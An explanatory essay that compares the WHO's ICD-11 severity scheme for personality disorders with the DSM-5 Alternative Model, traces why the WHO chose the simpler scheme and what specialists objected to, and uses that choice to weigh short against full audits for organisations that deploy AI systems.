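# Simple or full assessment: the WHO's choice on personality disorders and audit standards for AI deployers

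## What a short assessment gains and loses against a full one

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which its member states use to report health data. The latest revision, ICD-11, which the states approved in 2019, replaced the old list of personality disorders with a rating of whether a person has a personality disorder and, if so, whether it is mild, moderate or severe. Clinicians can add more detail, but this is optional because the WHO's experts thought a much fuller American model was too complicated for most of the world's clinics.

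Governments that want organisations to check the AI systems they use face a similar choice. A bank can pay for a long technical audit of its hiring software, but most village schools and rural clinics cannot pay for one. Should such organisations get a shorter audit, and what would the people affected by their software lose as a result?

### Two manuals and their users

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) covers all of medicine in more than 17,000 diagnostic categories. According to the WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026), 132 countries are at some stage of adopting ICD-11, in settings that range from national digital systems to paper-based primary care. Its users include clinicians, health insurers, who decide on reimbursement by its codes, and managers of national health programmes, as UNESCAP (2022), the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, points out.

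The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), published by the American Psychiatric Association, covers only mental disorders. According to the association's *What is the DSM?*, health professionals in the United States and much of the world treat the manual as the authoritative guide to diagnosis, lawyers and insurers also consult it, and its criteria are meant for trained professionals.

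Clark (2025), in *Wherefrom and Whither PD?*, attributes most of the differences between the ICD and the DSM on personality disorder to their purposes and users. The ICD has to make sense to the community health workers and traditional healers who often provide the only care in low-income countries such as Haiti and Somalia, which make up some 15 to 20% of WHO member states. It also comes at several levels of detail: a bare list of diagnoses with codes, a fuller clinical text, and a version with research criteria, which is still in preparation for ICD-11. The American Psychiatric Association may be heading the same way. According to its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), its strategic committee proposed diagnoses at different levels of specificity and severity, along with brief, free tools for recording how well a patient functions.

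A personality disorder is a long-standing pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that departs from cultural expectations and causes distress or trouble in daily life. The current DSM lists ten types, and a person with a severe disorder might meet the criteria for four or more of them at once, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Personality Disorders* page. Clinicians then tend to read the number of diagnoses as a sign of severity. Some of the detail in a long list of diagnoses therefore only indicates how severe the disorder is, which a severity rating records directly.

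### Who makes an AI system, who uses it and who checks it

The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has two useful terms for the parties to an AI audit, provider and deployer. A provider is an organisation or person that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A software firm that sells a program for sorting job applications is a provider, and a department store that runs the program on its applicants is a deployer. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards is both.

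An evaluation tests what the system does. The store might run the program on a thousand old applications and count how often it rejects qualified women and qualified men. An audit checks the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and records the result. The auditor might check whether the store ran that test in the past year, whether it told applicants about the software, and whether any staff member can overrule it. Many audits include an evaluation, but if the criteria concern only paperwork, a deployer can pass without anyone having tested the software.

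### Fidelity, usability, coverage, reliability and validity

An "instrument" here is any fixed way of assessing a case, such as a clinical interview or an audit form. When a child has a fever, a hospital can offer blood tests, an X-ray and a paediatrician, while the parents at home have a thermometer. The hospital work-up has higher fidelity, which is how much of the important information about a case an instrument records correctly when people use it as designed. The thermometer has higher usability, because the parents can use it at three in the morning with no training and little money. Coverage is the share of cases in which anyone uses the instrument, such as the share of feverish children whose temperature someone takes.

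Reliability is the extent to which different assessors reach the same result on the same case, as when two parents read the same temperature from a child's thermometer. Validity is the extent to which an instrument measures what its users want it to measure. If the thermometer reads two degrees low, the parents will agree on the wrong temperature, so it is reliable but not valid. An accurate thermometer is a valid measure of temperature but a poor measure of how ill the child is.

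A looser instrument is not necessarily less reliable. The clinical text of ICD-11 mostly avoids strict symptom counts and leaves more to the clinician's judgement. Reed, First and colleagues (2019), who took part in the revision, report in *Innovations and changes in the ICD-11 classification of mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* that diagnoses under it appear at least as reliable as those under strict criteria. Their evidence comes from field studies of the disorders that place the greatest burden on health services, so it is only a rough guide to personality disorders.

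Usability matters mainly because coverage depends on it. *Dimensional models of personality disorders* (2023) predicts that a complex model that clinicians must first learn is less likely to enter routine practice. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* (2020) likewise predicts that the WHO's attention to usefulness and global applicability will raise adoption and help in non-specialist settings. Reed and colleagues also tie usability to validity. If clinicians do not find a classification useful when they see a patient, they will not apply it faithfully, and national statistics based on their records will not be valid either.

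### A worked example

Suppose there are 10,000 serious cases, spread evenly over many sites. The figures in this example and its variations are invented. The sites could be clinics and the cases patients, or the sites could be town councils and the cases residents wronged by a faulty AI system. Assessors with the full instrument recognise 90% of serious cases at their site, but only 15% of sites have the staff and money to use it. Assessors with the short instrument recognise 70%, and 80% of sites can use it.

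Cases caught = all cases × share of sites using the instrument × share of cases recognised there

Full instrument: 10,000 × 0.15 × 0.90 = 1,350

Short instrument: 10,000 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 5,600

The short instrument catches more than four times as many as the full one, although it is the worse of the two at any site that could use either. The full instrument would catch as many if it covered about 62% of sites (0.62 × 0.90 ≈ 0.56), and at 80% it would catch 7,200. In general, it catches more whenever its coverage exceeds seven ninths (about 78%) of the short instrument's. The case for the short instrument therefore depends on present capacity, and training, money or better software could overturn it.

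If a regulator ordered every site to use the full instrument, it might catch no more cases than with the short one. The full instrument catches 90% of cases only where people use it as designed. If assessors at the 85% of sites without the means to do that filled in the forms as best they could and recognised half their cases, they would catch 4,250. With the 1,350 from the well-equipped sites, the total would be 5,600, the same number as with the short instrument, at much greater cost.

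A better policy is to use the full instrument at the 15% of sites that can manage it and the short one at another 65% that can manage only that. This catches 5,900 cases, 1,350 with the full instrument and 4,550 with the short one. That is only 300 more than the short instrument alone would catch, because so few sites can do the fuller work. Layered instruments, such as the WHO's scheme for personality disorders, work on this principle. They have a short required core and further detail that is optional or required only in some cases.

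### What the sum leaves out

The sum leaves out false alarms. Suppose another 90,000 people without a serious problem are spread over the same sites, and assessors wrongly flag 2% of those they see with the full instrument and 10% with the short one. The full instrument then produces 270 false alarms and 1,350 correct flags, so five flags in six are right. The short one produces 7,200 false alarms and 5,600 correct flags, so most of its flags are wrong. A false alarm may give a patient a needless label and needless treatment, or lead a council to drop a system that worked.

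Short instruments do not always find too many cases, though. ICD-11 defines post-traumatic stress disorder by three features, all of which a patient must show, while the DSM-5 criteria allow thousands of combinations of symptoms. *Less is more?* (2015) compared DSM-5 with the proposed ICD-11 rules across several groups of trauma survivors. The DSM-5 criteria gave the higher prevalence, but the paper could not establish whether they find too many cases or the ICD-11 rules too few. An instrument's strictness depends on the threshold its makers set, which can be high even for a short list. For manic episodes, the WHO added a requirement of increased activity or energy to avoid counting ordinary mood swings.

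A second omission, that of a whole kind of case, is harder to repair. The 70% is an average, and assessors with the short instrument could reach it by recognising all of the 7,000 cases of one kind and none of the 3,000 of another. Similarly, a short audit of hiring software might have questions about sex and race but none about disability. It would protect no disabled applicants, however many employers completed it, and nobody could detect the gap from the resulting statistics. The full instrument, used at 15% of sites, would catch 405 of the 3,000 cases that the short one misses, which is few but enough to alert somebody. Long instruments can have gaps too. Clark reports that researchers compared the standard questionnaire for the detailed American model, which covers 25 traits, with other personality questionnaires and found 13 more traits that it measures poorly.

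The sum also gives every case equal weight. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so 1,350 grave cases could matter more than 5,600 slight ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are very grave, and that assessors with the short instrument recognise only a tenth of these, while their overall rate stays at 70%. At 80% of sites, they catch 80 very grave cases and 5,520 others. Assessors with the full instrument, still at 15% of sites, catch 135 very grave cases and 1,215 others. The full instrument then does more good only if one very grave case outweighs about 78 of the others. It is easy to believe that a death outweighs that many delayed letters, but hard to believe that one refused loan outweighs that many others.

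### Three things "simple" can mean

People who call an assessment simple may mean that it has fewer questions. Clark's list of questionnaires for the ICD-11 traits includes two by the same pair of researchers, one with 60 items and the other with 121. The shorter one takes less of the patient's time but gives less detail. It does not change who must interpret the answers or whose account they rely on.

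A simple assessment may instead mean one that requires less skill from the assessor. Under ICD-10, a clinician had to know ten disorders, each with a substantial list of symptoms that often overlapped. Swales (2022), in *Problems With ICD-10*, notes how hard this was in countries with very few psychiatrists and even fewer experts on personality disorder. Reducing the number of questions does not necessarily reduce the skill needed. Judging whether a disorder is moderate or severe can demand more skill from a health worker than filling in fifty tick-boxes, and most small employers would be unable to complete a one-page audit form with the item "Is the system fair?"

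The third meaning is weaker proof, because the assessor takes the word of the person or organisation under assessment, where a fuller procedure would have somebody check. Psychology relies heavily on self-report. Clark cites a review of 229 studies of the American model's traits, 93% of which used self-report alone. How much is lost varies. In one study that Clark describes, patients' ratings of their own difficulties correlated at 0.60 with clinicians' ICD-11 diagnoses, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation at all. That is a respectable correlation, but the two methods would still place many patients differently. An interview only partly solves the problem, since the interviewer also depends on what the patient chooses to tell, just as an auditor who talks only to the deployer's managers depends on what they choose to tell.

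Self-report is the riskiest way to simplify AI audits, because a deployer has more reason than most patients to give a flattering answer. It could bring coverage close to 100% and still miss the worst cases, if the organisations with most to hide report least. European law has a separate term, "conformity assessment body", for a third party that tests, certifies or inspects. The WHO made its scheme shorter and easier to apply but left the diagnosis with the clinician. Its choice is therefore a precedent for audits that have fewer questions or need less expertise, but not for letting deployers certify themselves.

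## The two models of personality disorder the WHO could have used

The WHO's experts turned down the fuller model, the Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders (AMPD). It appears in Section III of the DSM-5, behind the main text, which still has the old list of ten types. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Alternative DSM-5 Model for Personality Disorders* (2013), the association's trustees printed both because they wanted continuity with current practice and a new approach that would address the old list's faults.

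The AMPD and ICD-11 both treat a personality disorder as having a degree and a style. The degree is how badly the disorder impairs the person's life, and the style is the set of traits behind the impairment. For example, two men may both fail to keep friends, one because he bullies people and the other because he is afraid of them.

### The Alternative DSM-5 Model

A clinician using the AMPD works through seven criteria, labelled A to G. Criterion A covers how well the patient functions and has four elements. Identity (a stable sense of who one is) and self-direction (the pursuit of coherent goals) make up "self" functioning. Empathy (an understanding of other people) and intimacy (the capacity for close and lasting relationships) make up "interpersonal" functioning. Each element has three subcomponents, 12 in all. For empathy, they are understanding other people's experiences and motives,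 tolerating different views, and seeing how one's own behaviour affects others.

The clinician then picks one of five levels for the patient's functioning as a whole, from 0 (little or no impairment) to 4 (extreme impairment). A grid describes each element at each level. For intimacy, a person at level 1 has lasting relationships that lack some depth. At level 2, the person wants and forms relationships, but they may be largely superficial. At level 3, the person still has some desire for closeness but can seldom sustain close relationships. At level 4, the person has almost no interest in others or expects only harm from them.

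A diagnosis requires level 2 or above. *Personality Disorders in DSM-5 Section III* reports that the model's developers based the criterion on data from more than 2,000 patients and members of the public, and set the threshold where clinicians could identify personality disorder most accurately and efficiently.

Criterion B concerns traits, which are tendencies to feel, perceive, think and behave in fairly consistent ways across time and situations. The AMPD has 25 narrow traits, called facets, in five broad domains:

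- Negative affectivity (frequent and intense negative emotions): emotional lability, anxiousness, separation insecurity, submissiveness, hostility and perseveration, which is carrying on with something long after it has stopped working.
- Detachment (avoidance of people and of emotion): withdrawal, intimacy avoidance, anhedonia (a lack of enjoyment), depressivity, restricted affectivity (little emotional reaction) and suspiciousness.
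- Antagonism (behaviour that sets a person against others): manipulativeness, deceitfulness, grandiosity, attention seeking and callousness.
- Disinhibition (acting on impulse without regard to consequences): irresponsibility, impulsivity, distractibility, risk taking and a lack of rigid perfectionism.
- Psychoticism (odd or eccentric thought and behaviour): unusual beliefs and experiences, eccentricity, and cognitive and perceptual dysregulation.

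Some facets belong to more than one domain. Hostility, for instance, counts towards both antagonism and negative affectivity. To meet Criterion B, a patient needs at least one trait at a pathological level. The clinician judges this from an interview, a comparison with population norms, or both.

Clinicians usually measure the traits with the Personality Inventory for DSM-5, a 220-item questionnaire that the patient fills in. Another version is for a spouse or someone else who knows the patient well. *Application of the ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* (Bach and First, 2018) describes a structured interview for clinicians who prefer to ask the questions themselves. One of its modules covers the level of functioning and another covers the 25 facets.

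The American Psychiatric Association says a detailed assessment draws on both the patient and an informant for every facet. It allows a clinician who is short of time to review only the five domains if a general portrait is enough, but says this is not sufficient when the personality problems are themselves the focus of treatment.

Criteria C to G separate personality disorder from things that resemble it. The impairment and the traits must be relatively inflexible and show in a broad range of situations (C). They must also be fairly stable and have begun by adolescence or early adulthood (D). The clinician must check that they are not better explained by another mental disorder (E), by the effects of a substance or a medical condition (F), or by what is normal for the patient's age or culture (G).

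The last step is to name the disorder. The AMPD keeps six: antisocial, avoidant, borderline, narcissistic, obsessive-compulsive and schizotypal. Each has its own list of four typical difficulties in functioning, and the patient must show at least two. Each also has its own short list of traits. Avoidant personality disorder requires three of four traits, including anxiousness. Borderline personality disorder requires four of seven, including at least one of impulsivity, risk taking and hostility. Antisocial personality disorder requires six of seven, and the patient must be at least 18.

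A patient who meets the general criteria but fits none of the six named disorders receives the diagnosis "personality disorder – trait specified", with a list of the relevant traits. This diagnosis also covers the four types that the AMPD drops from the old list (paranoid, schizoid, histrionic and dependent). Clark thinks it could replace the six named disorders too, since so many patients qualify for several at once. If so, the AMPD could drop one of its steps without losing much information about patients.

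### The ICD-11 model

A clinician using ICD-11 also begins with seven general requirements. The patient must have problems with the self, with relationships, or with both, and the problems must have lasted about two years or more. They must appear in maladaptive patterns of thought, emotion and behaviour, and in more than one kind of situation. The clinician has to rule out the patient's stage of development and culture as the main explanation, and also rule out drugs and other illnesses. The disturbance must cause substantial distress or significant impairment.

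According to Clark, five of these requirements are almost paraphrases of the AMPD's Criteria C to G. The clearest difference is that an AMPD diagnosis requires the disorder to have begun in youth, whereas under ICD-11 a person may develop one late in life, for instance after losing the people who had helped to compensate for earlier difficulties.

The clinician then rates the disorder as mild, moderate or severe, or uses the code for "severity unspecified". The guidelines, as Bach and First summarise them, list 16 aspects of functioning to consider. Four concern the self, four concern relationships, and eight concern how the patient feels, thinks and acts. The list is longer than the AMPD's 12 subcomponents, but the clinician does not score each aspect separately. Bach, Kramer and colleagues (2022), in *The ICD-11 classification of personality disorders*, stress that clinicians should use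 the descriptions of each level to guide a global judgement, not as criteria.

"Personality difficulty" falls below the threshold for a personality disorder. It is not a mental disorder, and ICD-11 lists it in a different chapter, among the factors that influence a person's health. A clinician might use it for a patient whose perfectionism complicates the treatment of another condition, or for one who has recovered from a personality disorder but still has traces of it.

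The clinician can also add up to five optional trait specifiers: negative affectivity, detachment, disinhibition, dissociality (disregard for the rights and feelings of others) and anankastia (rigid perfectionism and a need for control). Each is recorded as present or absent, although the traits vary in degree. Patients with more severe disorders tend to have more of these traits, according to Find-A-Code's *6D11 Prominent personality traits or patterns*, a copy of the ICD-11 entry on a website for medical coders.

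Five traits, each marked present or absent, allow 31 combinations with at least one trait present. With three levels of severity, that makes 93 possible descriptions of a patient. Bach and colleagues count this as a strength but also as a weakness, because 93 may be too many for everyday communication. Counted the same way, the 25 facets of the AMPD allow more than 33 million patterns, not including severity.

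The other option is the borderline pattern, which the WHO added as a compromise with specialists. It applies to patients with at least five of nine features, such as frantic efforts to avoid abandonment, repeated self-harm and chronic feelings of emptiness. The features come from the DSM's borderline diagnosis. The borderline pattern is the only part of the ICD-11 model in which the clinician counts symptoms.

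### What moves a patient from one level to the next

*Problems With ICD-10* lists four things that determine severity under ICD-11: how far the disturbance affects the patient's relationships and sense of self, how intense and broad its emotional, cognitive and behavioural signs are, how much distress or impairment it causes, and how great the risk of harm is to the patient or others. Bach and First apply the guidelines to five patients, with at least one on either side of each boundary.

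One case is a 19-year-old student with anorexia and unrelenting standards for herself. She did well at school and kept good relationships with her friends, her mother and her siblings, so Bach and First recorded a personality difficulty. They would have recorded a mild disorder only if her perfectionism had disrupted her work or many of her relationships.

In a mild disorder, some areas of functioning remain sound, and the patient keeps some relationships or holds down a job. In a moderate one, most relationships suffer, and sometimes the patient or someone else comes to harm. Bach and First's example of a moderate disorder is a 53-year-old accountant who was sure he knew the right solution to most problems. He left one company after another because he quarrelled with superiors and emotionally abused colleagues, and he had no healthy relationships, even within his family.

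A severe disorder damages almost every part of life, and harm is common. Bach and First rated a 29-year-old woman's disorder severe. She had lost all her reliable friends, could not keep a regular job, and had made several serious suicide attempts. Under stress, she heard voices telling her to punish herself.

Bach and First rated the accountant's disorder as moderate because he was still productive and could keep some relationships going for a time. Another clinician could reasonably have chosen severe, because the guidelines' examples of severe disorder include a person who cannot sustain regular work because of interpersonal difficulties, which describes him rather well.

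It is also unclear whether severe disorder must involve harm. The guidelines say it is "often" associated with harm to oneself or others, but *Problems With ICD-10* says in one passage that it always entails such harm. A clinician who took "always" literally would not give a severe rating to a patient who had withdrawn from everybody and could no longer work but had not harmed themselves or anyone else.

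### How the levels and traits correspond

Bach and First provide a conversion between the two models so that clinicians could use the AMPD's interview and questionnaire to make an ICD-11 diagnosis until the ICD-11 had its own.

| AMPD | ICD-11 |
|---|---|
| Level 0, little or no impairment | No personality disorder or difficulty |
| Level 1, some impairment | Personality difficulty |
| Level 2, moderate impairment | Mild personality disorder |
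| Level 3, severe impairment | Moderate personality disorder |
| Level 4, extreme impairment | Severe personality disorder |
| Negative affectivity | Negative affectivity |
| Detachment | Detachment |
| Antagonism | Dissociality |
| Disinhibition | Disinhibition |
| Psychoticism | No trait specifier |
| No domain, but facets of rigid perfectionism and perseveration | Anankastia |

Both models set the same threshold for a diagnosis, but their severity labels differ by one step. A patient with "severe impairment" under the AMPD has a "moderate personality disorder" under ICD-11, so a clinician reading a colleague's report needs to know which model it uses.

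Psychoticism has no counterpart among the ICD-11 traits because the WHO classes schizotypal disorder with schizophrenia. Distorted perceptions under stress still count towards severity in ICD-11, and the voices that the 29-year-old woman heard were one of the reasons for her severity rating. Under the AMPD, a clinician could record the voices as a trait.

Only ICD-11 has a separate domain for anankastia. The AMPD covers much of the same content in two domains, with perseveration under negative affectivity and rigid perfectionism at the low end of disinhibition.

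### One patient under both models

Another of Bach and First's patients is a 36-year-old man with a history of panic attacks and recurrent depression. He is intelligent and sensitive but has not completed any degree since high school. His parents neglected him, and as a teenager he had virtually no friends and let his peers take advantage of him. As an adult he has kept away from people and avoided intimacy so as not to feel criticised, ashamed or rejected. But he has a permanent job and a couple of relationships besides those with his two brothers. Under ICD-10, he met the criteria for both avoidant and dependent personality disorder.

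Bach and First's ICD-11 diagnosis is mild personality disorder with prominent negative affectivity and detachment. They rate the disorder as mild because the patient keeps his job and some healthy relationships. They add that it would probably have been moderate when he was younger and had almost no friends. His traits have stayed the same, so the diagnosis reflects his improvement through the change in severity.

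They do not code him under the AMPD, but their conversion puts him at level 2, and their description gives much of the other information needed for a diagnosis. His poor self-esteem is a difficulty with identity and his fear of closeness is a difficulty with intimacy, so he has difficulties in two of the four elements. He also shows anxiousness, withdrawal and intimacy avoidance, three of the four traits on the avoidant list. (The description does not mention the fourth, anhedonia.) That is enough for avoidant personality disorder. Dependent personality disorder is not among the AMPD's six disorders, but the clinician can note submissiveness and depressivity as additional traits. The full diagnosis might be "avoidant personality disorder, level 2, with submissiveness and depressivity".

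How much more work this takes depends on what counts as a judgement. The table below counts each general requirement, each element or overall rating of functioning, each trait, and the choice of a name as one judgement. It also counts the borderline pattern as one, although a clinician who suspects it must check nine features.

| Assessment | What the clinician judges | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-11, required part | 7 general requirements, 1 severity rating | 8 |
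| ICD-11, with every option | The same, plus 5 traits and the borderline pattern | 14 |
| AMPD, traits by domain | Criteria C to G, 4 elements, 1 overall level, 5 domains | 15 |
| AMPD, in full | Criteria C to G, 4 elements, 1 overall level, 25 facets, 1 choice of name | 36 |

Most of the difference comes from the facets. Without them, the full AMPD would need 11 judgements, only three more than the required part of ICD-11. The shortest version of the AMPD is about as long as the longest version of ICD-11. However, it allows only the "trait specified" diagnosis, because the six named disorders depend on particular facets.

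The ICD-11 severity rating is harder than the totals suggest. To choose between mild and moderate, the clinician must weigh the patient's self-esteem, friendships, work, emotions and risk of harm together, which is much the same task as choosing a level under the AMPD.

### What only the AMPD records

The AMPD diagnosis includes three things that the 36-year-old man's ICD-11 codes leave out: the name of his disorder, the elements of functioning he has difficulty with, and his individual facets. The facets probably matter most to a therapist. "Negative affectivity" covers anxiety, anger, shame and mistrust, and none of the man's ICD-11 codes indicates that he tends to give in to other people. A clinician can write this in the notes, but a colleague who sees only the codes will not know it.

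Very different patients can also get the same codes. In Bach and First's tentative conversion from the old ICD-10 types, the avoidant and paranoid types both correspond to negative affectivity with detachment. An avoidant patient might stay at home because he expects people to find him inadequate, and a paranoid patient because he expects them to cheat him. If both disorders are mild, the two patients may have the same ICD-11 diagnosis. Under the AMPD, the first patient's record would include anxiousness and the second's would include suspiciousness. A similar table in *Practical implications of ICD-11 personality disorder classifications* adds dissociality to the paranoid type, which would separate the two patients, but only if the clinician judged that trait prominent enough to record.

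Bach and First reply that the combination of traits is itself informative. Negative affectivity tends to appear as depression, anxiety and guilt when combined with detachment, and as anger and contempt when combined with dissociality. This helps distinguish the timid man from the aggressive one, but is less useful for distinguishing him from the suspicious one.

### Required in one model, optional in the other

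These losses affect a small part of the models. Both rate self and interpersonal functioning, with three levels above the same threshold. They also have nearly the same general requirements and share four trait domains. In Clark's comparison, the most notable difference is that an AMPD diagnosis requires traits, whereas the trait specifiers in ICD-11 are optional.

ICD-11 therefore requires a severity rating and lets clinicians add traits. The WHO intends the two parts for different settings. Reed and colleagues write that in non-specialist settings, the severity rating is simple to use and helps to separate patients who need complex treatment from those who need something simpler. In more specialised settings, the traits can guide the choice of treatment. The WHO's *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* is accordingly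 meant for primary care physicians as well as mental health professionals.

*Personality Disorders in DSM-5 Section III* points out that clinicians can also use the AMPD in stages, rating the level of functioning first and using the result to decide whether a patient needs the full assessment. But a clinician who stops after that rating has only screened the patient. Under ICD-11, a family doctor who has checked the general requirements and rated the severity as "moderate" has made a complete diagnosis, even if nobody records whether the patient is timid or aggressive.

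## Why the WHO chose the severity scheme

The WHO wanted to replace ICD-10's personality disorders because clinicians used them so little. Geoffrey Reed, who coordinated the WHO's revision of the mental disorders chapter, listed the faults in a letter to a psychiatric journal in 2018. Clinicians diagnosed far fewer personality disorders than one would expect, given how common these are among people with other mental disorders. Of the ten specific disorders, only borderline and dissocial (the ICD's name for antisocial) personality disorder appeared with any frequency in public databases. Most patients with severe disorders met the requirements for several at once. ICD-10 also described personality disorders as persisting for many years, although studies had found them less stable than that.

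*Making Sense of the ICD-11* (2023) reports that clinicians who chose neither of the two favourite diagnoses tended to use a catch-all, such as "mixed" or "not otherwise specified". Such a code records that the patient has a personality disorder, but not which kind or how severe it is. Most of the detail in ICD-10's ten types never reached the records.

### What the WHO asked for

The WHO appointed a Working Group of twelve under the psychiatrist Peter Tyrer and asked it whether a dimensional approach would be useful and feasible. Such an approach rates people by degree, whereas ICD-10 sorted them into types. The WHO also insisted that health workers in poorer settings be able to use the result without much specialist training.

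Every working group on mental disorders had to follow two principles, clinical utility and global applicability. A classification has clinical utility if it helps clinicians treat patients, for instance by helping them choose a treatment or predict the course of the illness. It is globally applicable if it works across countries, cultures and health systems. Reed and colleagues report that every group had members from all six WHO regions. A substantial proportion came from low- and middle-income countries, where more than 80% of the world's people live. The groups also had to consider the American Psychiatric Association's draft material for DSM-5. They could depart from it for a good conceptual reason but were supposed to avoid arbitrary differences, so the Working Group needed a reason to turn down the AMPD.

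Clinical utility mattered to the WHO partly because national statistics are only as accurate as the codes that clinicians record. For example, a health ministry that counted its ICD-10 records of avoidant personality disorder would have found very few and might have concluded that hardly anyone needed treatment for it.

This argument depends on clinicians reading the diagnostic text, and there is some evidence that they do. Reed and colleagues cite a survey in which clinicians regularly used the text and often went through it systematically for a first diagnosis, contrary to a widespread belief that they only look up codes for billing. But this does not show that a shorter system is more useful. The statistics suffer whenever clinicians neglect a system, which they may do because it takes too long, the WHO's greater worry, or because it gives them too little help with treatment, which worried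 its critics more.

The WHO had good reason to worry, given the clinics it had in mind. In low- and middle-income countries, fewer than 5% of people with major depression receive minimally adequate treatment, against about 20% in rich countries. Community health workers provide much of the care in the poorest countries, and they can do skilled work after brief training. In India, lay counsellors with three months' training have treated fairly severe depression with good results. But their training time is limited, and a course on 25 personality facets would compete for it with courses on depression and psychosis.

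A severity rating can help these workers decide which patients to refer, but it is less useful where there is nobody to refer them to. The WHO also planned a separate version of the classification for primary care, so a specialist could fairly ask why the main version had to be simple too. One possible reason is that both versions supply data for the same national statistics.

### The recommendation against the AMPD

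*Reclassifying personality disorders* (Tyrer, Crawford and Mulder, 2011) presented the Working Group's plan in *The Lancet* two years before the AMPD appeared in print. The group wanted to replace all ten types with a severity rating and a few broad traits. Clark, who was the group's liaison with the DSM, describes the WHO as building on the growing evidence for the AMPD, but the dates suggest that the two models developed side by side.

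The group took its traits from research on the old diagnoses. In the editorial *Personality disorders*, Mulder (2024), who was a member, describes a systematic review of studies that had looked for broad dimensions underlying the ten types. The studies differed in their patients and methods but found much the same three to five dimensions. One of these, externalising, ranged from psychopathy to mere impulsiveness, so after much debate the group added disinhibition as a separate trait. Mulder concedes that the data were limited, because most researchers had studied only one type.

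Reed wrote that the Working Group recommended against the AMPD because its members saw it as "too complicated for implementation in most clinical settings around the world". He gave this reason in part of one sentence and cited no study to support it. He did not specify which parts of the AMPD were too complicated or whether anyone had tried them in such a setting. His letter included the usual notice that its views were his own and not necessarily the WHO's.

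The WHO's mental health department appointed the Working Group and later brought in outside specialists to revise the group's proposal. The group only made a recommendation, and the World Health Assembly, which consists of the health ministers of all member states, made the final decision. Personality disorders were a very small part of what the ministers approved in 2019. According to Somma, Keeley and Bach (2023), in *Community series in ICD-11 personality disorders*, countries could start to adopt ICD-11 in January 2022.

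Reed's letter, the critics' main paper and Mulder's editorial mention no trial comparing the AMPD with the severity scheme in a low-income country. The critics knew of only one small field trial of the draft, which Kim and colleagues published in 2014. It compared the draft with the traditional types, so it could not have shown that the AMPD was harder to use. Three of its five authors sat on the Working Group. Mulder calls the lack of data a familiar dilemma: the old system was so poor that it needed radical change, but a radically new system has little research behind it because nobody has used it yet.

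The WHO could have run a trial, though. It could have trained health workers at some clinics in the AMPD and at others in the severity scheme, then asked specialists to reassess a sample of the patients. The results would have shown how many patients each group of clinics assessed (coverage) and how many serious cases it recognised (fidelity). The choice between a short and a full instrument depends on these two figures.

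Even without such figures, the Working Group's judgement is plausible for the full AMPD. A village health worker is unlikely to have time for a 220-item questionnaire, or the training to interpret the answers. The judgement is less obviously right for the shorter version of the AMPD, which leaves out the facets and named disorders. Reed did not say whether the group considered that version.

The American Psychiatric Association had also kept the AMPD out of the main text of its manual. According to *How Will Clinicians Utilize the Alternative DSM-5-TR Section III Model*, its personality disorders work group and the manual's task force had both recommended that the AMPD replace the old types, but several prominent scholars had called the developing model "too complex". The trustees held it back for further research, according to *A Proposed Classification of ICD-11 Severity Degrees of Personality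 Pathology*. Clark now thinks this was probably the better outcome, because many psychiatrists would have objected to the difficulty of an unfamiliar system.

The trustees' decision gives the Working Group some support, since even well-trained American clinicians might have struggled with the model. But clinicians can learn an unfamiliar model, while ten years of research on the AMPD will not supply a psychiatrist to a clinic that has none. The association, which began to reconsider in 2021, could therefore sensibly change its mind without giving the WHO a reason to do the same.

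### What the specialists feared losing

Most of the public argument was about whether to abolish the types, and little of it was about the needs of poor clinics. Herpertz, Huprich and colleagues (2017) wrote *The Challenge of Transforming the Diagnostic System of Personality Disorders* on behalf of the boards of three professional societies (international, European and North American). They accepted much of the case against ICD-10, including the overlap between types, and noted that some patients stop meeting the criteria for any type but still function badly for years. They also thought the WHO's draft looked simple to use and that its severity rating was valuable.

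Herpertz and colleagues worried mainly that severity alone would decide who received treatment. A service might take on a "severe" patient without knowing whether the patient was violent or terrified of other people. The draft also set no threshold at which a trait became pathological, so they feared that insurers and health ministries would decide for themselves who was ill enough to deserve care.

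The societies worried most about borderline personality disorder, which they estimated affects up to 3% of the population. Psychotherapies for it work about as well as treatments for other mental disorders, and researchers had tested them on patients with that diagnosis. Without the diagnosis, therapists would find it harder to tell which patients the evidence applied to, and insurers might stop paying. Reed acknowledged the risk that patients would lose access to treatment. In some countries, these patients had gained services partly because advocates could point to treatments that worked.

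Mulder replies that many different therapies are about equally effective, and that none has been shown to work on borderline personality disorder specifically rather than on distress and poor functioning in general. If he is right, therapists would lose little guidance if the label were dropped. Patients could still lose their treatment, because an insurer may require the label even if the therapy doesn't depend on it.

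Herpertz and colleagues also objected that the draft based severity on how badly people functioned and whether they did harm, but not on how much they suffered. They argued that this would make the diagnosis hard to explain to a patient without giving offence. They added that researchers did not know whether patients preferred types or dimensions. They also questioned why personality disorders should lose fine distinctions when the WHO was keeping them elsewhere in the same chapter, including a separate diagnosis for possession trance disorder.

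They also predicted that clinicians would keep matching patients to the familiar types, whatever the new manual required. This used the WHO's own argument about clinical utility against its draft. If clinicians thought in types and recorded severity only because they had to, the new statistics might be no better than the old ones.

The societies wanted the WHO to keep a hybrid model like the AMPD, with six redefined types, until researchers had run head-to-head trials and asked patients for their views. A delay would have left clinicians with ICD-10, under which they missed many diagnoses, so the societies' view that waiting would do no harm is hard to accept. Adopting the hybrid at once would have avoided the delay, but Herpertz and colleagues did not explain how a clinic without specialists could use it.

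Other specialists disputed the societies' right to speak for the field. In *Commentary on "The Challenge of Transforming the Diagnostic System of Personality Disorders"*, a reply with 46 authors, Hopwood, Krueger and colleagues (2019) called on the societies to publish their letters to the WHO. Herpertz and colleagues had presented their paper as approved by three elected boards, but Hopwood and colleagues answered that not all the societies had elected board members. Hopwood and colleagues did not endorse the WHO's draft either, and most of them would probably have designed it differently.

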